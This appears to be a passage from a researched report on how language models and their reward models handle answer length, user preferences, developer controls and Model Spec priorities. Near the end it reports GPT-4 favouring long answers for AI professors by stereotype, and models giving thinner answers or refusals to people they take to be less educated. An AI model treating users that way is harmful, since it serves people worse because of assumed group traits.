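Without a profile, five of the six models leaned towards verbose answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. With a full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best accuracy was about 75%. It exceeded 99% when the models saw only the preferences relevant to the choice. Part of that difference comes from the study's design, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given just the relevant preferences.

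When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, with no instruction about which mattered more, all six models chose the preferred style more often, by about 33 percentage points on average. The gap persisted in a further test with four statements about values and four about style, so the imbalance in the profiles did not cause it. The models' errors with full profiles therefore don't mean that they overlooked requests about style.

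A reward model might therefore give too much weight to a stored preference for brevity and pick a short answer that conflicts with something the user cares about more. The test also understates the drawbacks of brevity, because GPT-4o was instructed to preserve the full meaning in both versions. Real short answers often leave things out, as *Remembered as Brief* found when models learned that a user liked concise replies.

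Training a reward model on explicit length requirements, as Cai and colleagues did, makes the problem easier because the user states the length and the model doesn't have to identify which parts of a long profile matter.

### What developers offer and promise

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have the most precise controls. OpenAI's help page on response length lists token caps, verbosity settings, clear instructions, examples and stop sequences, which are pieces of text that make the model stop writing. It presents shorter answers as a way to save money and time and to avoid wordiness.

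Unlike a verbosity setting, a token cap stops the model at the limit, whether or not it has finished. When Fradkin and colleagues first collected answers for their simulation, a limit of 1,500 tokens cut off about one in five. A user who wants a summary gets little from the first half of a long explanation, particularly if a warning at the end is cut off.

Chatbot users mostly control the length of answers by saying what they want. They can ask for a short answer in the conversation, or write custom instructions that apply to every conversation. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* notes that such settings usually invite people to describe their preferences in broad terms, such as accurate, creative or concise. A memory feature can also save preferences that a user mentions. Kirk and colleagues explain that commercial services usually personalise answers by adding information about the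 user to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation begins.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, also covers length. The first version, from May 2024, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", as listed in Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*. Under this default, a model should give useful content without padding and keep to any stated limit. The default doesn't define how much detail counts as thorough, so that still depends on a reward model or a rater.

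Later versions give users more explicit control. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to maximise people's freedom to customise the assistant, as far as that is safe and feasible. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. But when instructions conflict, OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's.

In a test from OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and a user then asks for three to choose from. The correct response under the Model Spec is one haiku, because the developer's instruction outranks the user's. Someone using a company's customer service bot may likewise be unable to get a longer answer, however clearly they ask.

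*SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge how closely models from six developers followed documents such as Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on that constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules. These averages cover many kinds of behaviour, so they can't show how well either model responds to a request for brevity.

### How reliably models obey

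Models usually write shorter or longer answers when a user asks them to. In *Remembered as Brief*, a single stated preference cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's typical reply by more than four-fifths. In the experiment by Ghate and colleagues, GPT-4o's verbose versions were more than four times as long as its concise ones.

Models are less reliable at keeping to an exact limit. Those in PRISM were told to stay under 50 words, but their median answer had 57, so more than half went over. These models date from 2023, and the typical answer was only slightly too long, but even a strict-sounding instruction worked more like a rough target.

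Current models follow instructions better in general. Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering all the text-based parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response on a seven-point scale, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking was especially large in the section on doing the best work, at almost 30 percentage points.

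Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for length, and they caution against reading much into the absolute scores, because the prompts don't reflect how often each situation comes up. A simple length test could be much stricter than a general one. A program can count the words, but it would also need a list of necessary points to tell whether the model met the limit by leaving out something important.

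Following a length instruction can also cause problems when it applies to every conversation. Someone who asks for short answers because they mostly look up facts may later ask about a drug interaction. If the model follows the saved preference, it might leave out details the person would have wanted, but a longer answer would go against the setting.

### Who benefits from controls

A length setting helps people who know it exists, realise the default doesn't suit them and can describe what they want. Everyone else keeps the length that training produced. People who read slowly or use a second language might gain most from shorter answers, but they may also find it harder to write a precise instruction. This is an inference, because neither the Arena study nor PRISM-X measured who changes such settings.

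Asking in the conversation needs less knowledge, since anyone can type "shorter, please". But the user has to receive the long answer first, and listening to it with a screen reader can take minutes. Asking for missing detail is harder still, because the user may not know that a short answer has left something out.

Developers could spare people the effort by inferring the right length from who they are, but a model may then rely on a stereotype. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of preferences for 50 famous people, including five AI professors. A language model wrote the answers without information about the person, and GPT-4 picked the one it predicted each person would like best.

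Across the whole dataset, preferred and rejected answers were similar in length. When GPT-4 chose on behalf of the AI professors, who made no choices themselves, it clearly favoured longer answers, and its explanations used words such as "expert" unusually often. Tang and colleagues suggest GPT-4 assumed professors want all the detail they can get. People who checked a sample of GPT-4's labels agreed with 78% of them, but the sample covered only politicians and entertainers.

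An expert might well want a shorter answer that skips the background they already know. A model trained on these labels would learn to give professors long answers anyway. A model making the same kind of guess could also give thinner answers to people it takes to be less educated, as in the refusals that Poole-Dayan and colleagues recorded.

The Arena simulation suggests that a wrong guess does little harm on average. Answers written for one simulated user were worth only 0.01 points less to a different user than answers written without instructions. But this averages over every mismatched pair among the 100 simulated users, so gains for people with similar tastes can offset losses for people with opposite ones. The average may therefore not reflect the harm from guessing by stereotype, which repeats the same mistake for the same group.

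People also prefer to be asked what they want rather than have it inferred. Participants in PRISM-X rated different kinds of personalisation on usefulness, comfort and how much control they left them. Methods that rely on stated preferences or ratings averaged 74 points out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. Participants found the use of chat history helpful but felt that it reduced their control.

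Asking users directly how long they want answers to be would avoid most of the guesswork, and the PRISM reanalysis suggests that people's requests are informative. Users would need to be able to change their choice easily, because the same person may want one sentence about boiling an egg and a full page about a diagnosis.
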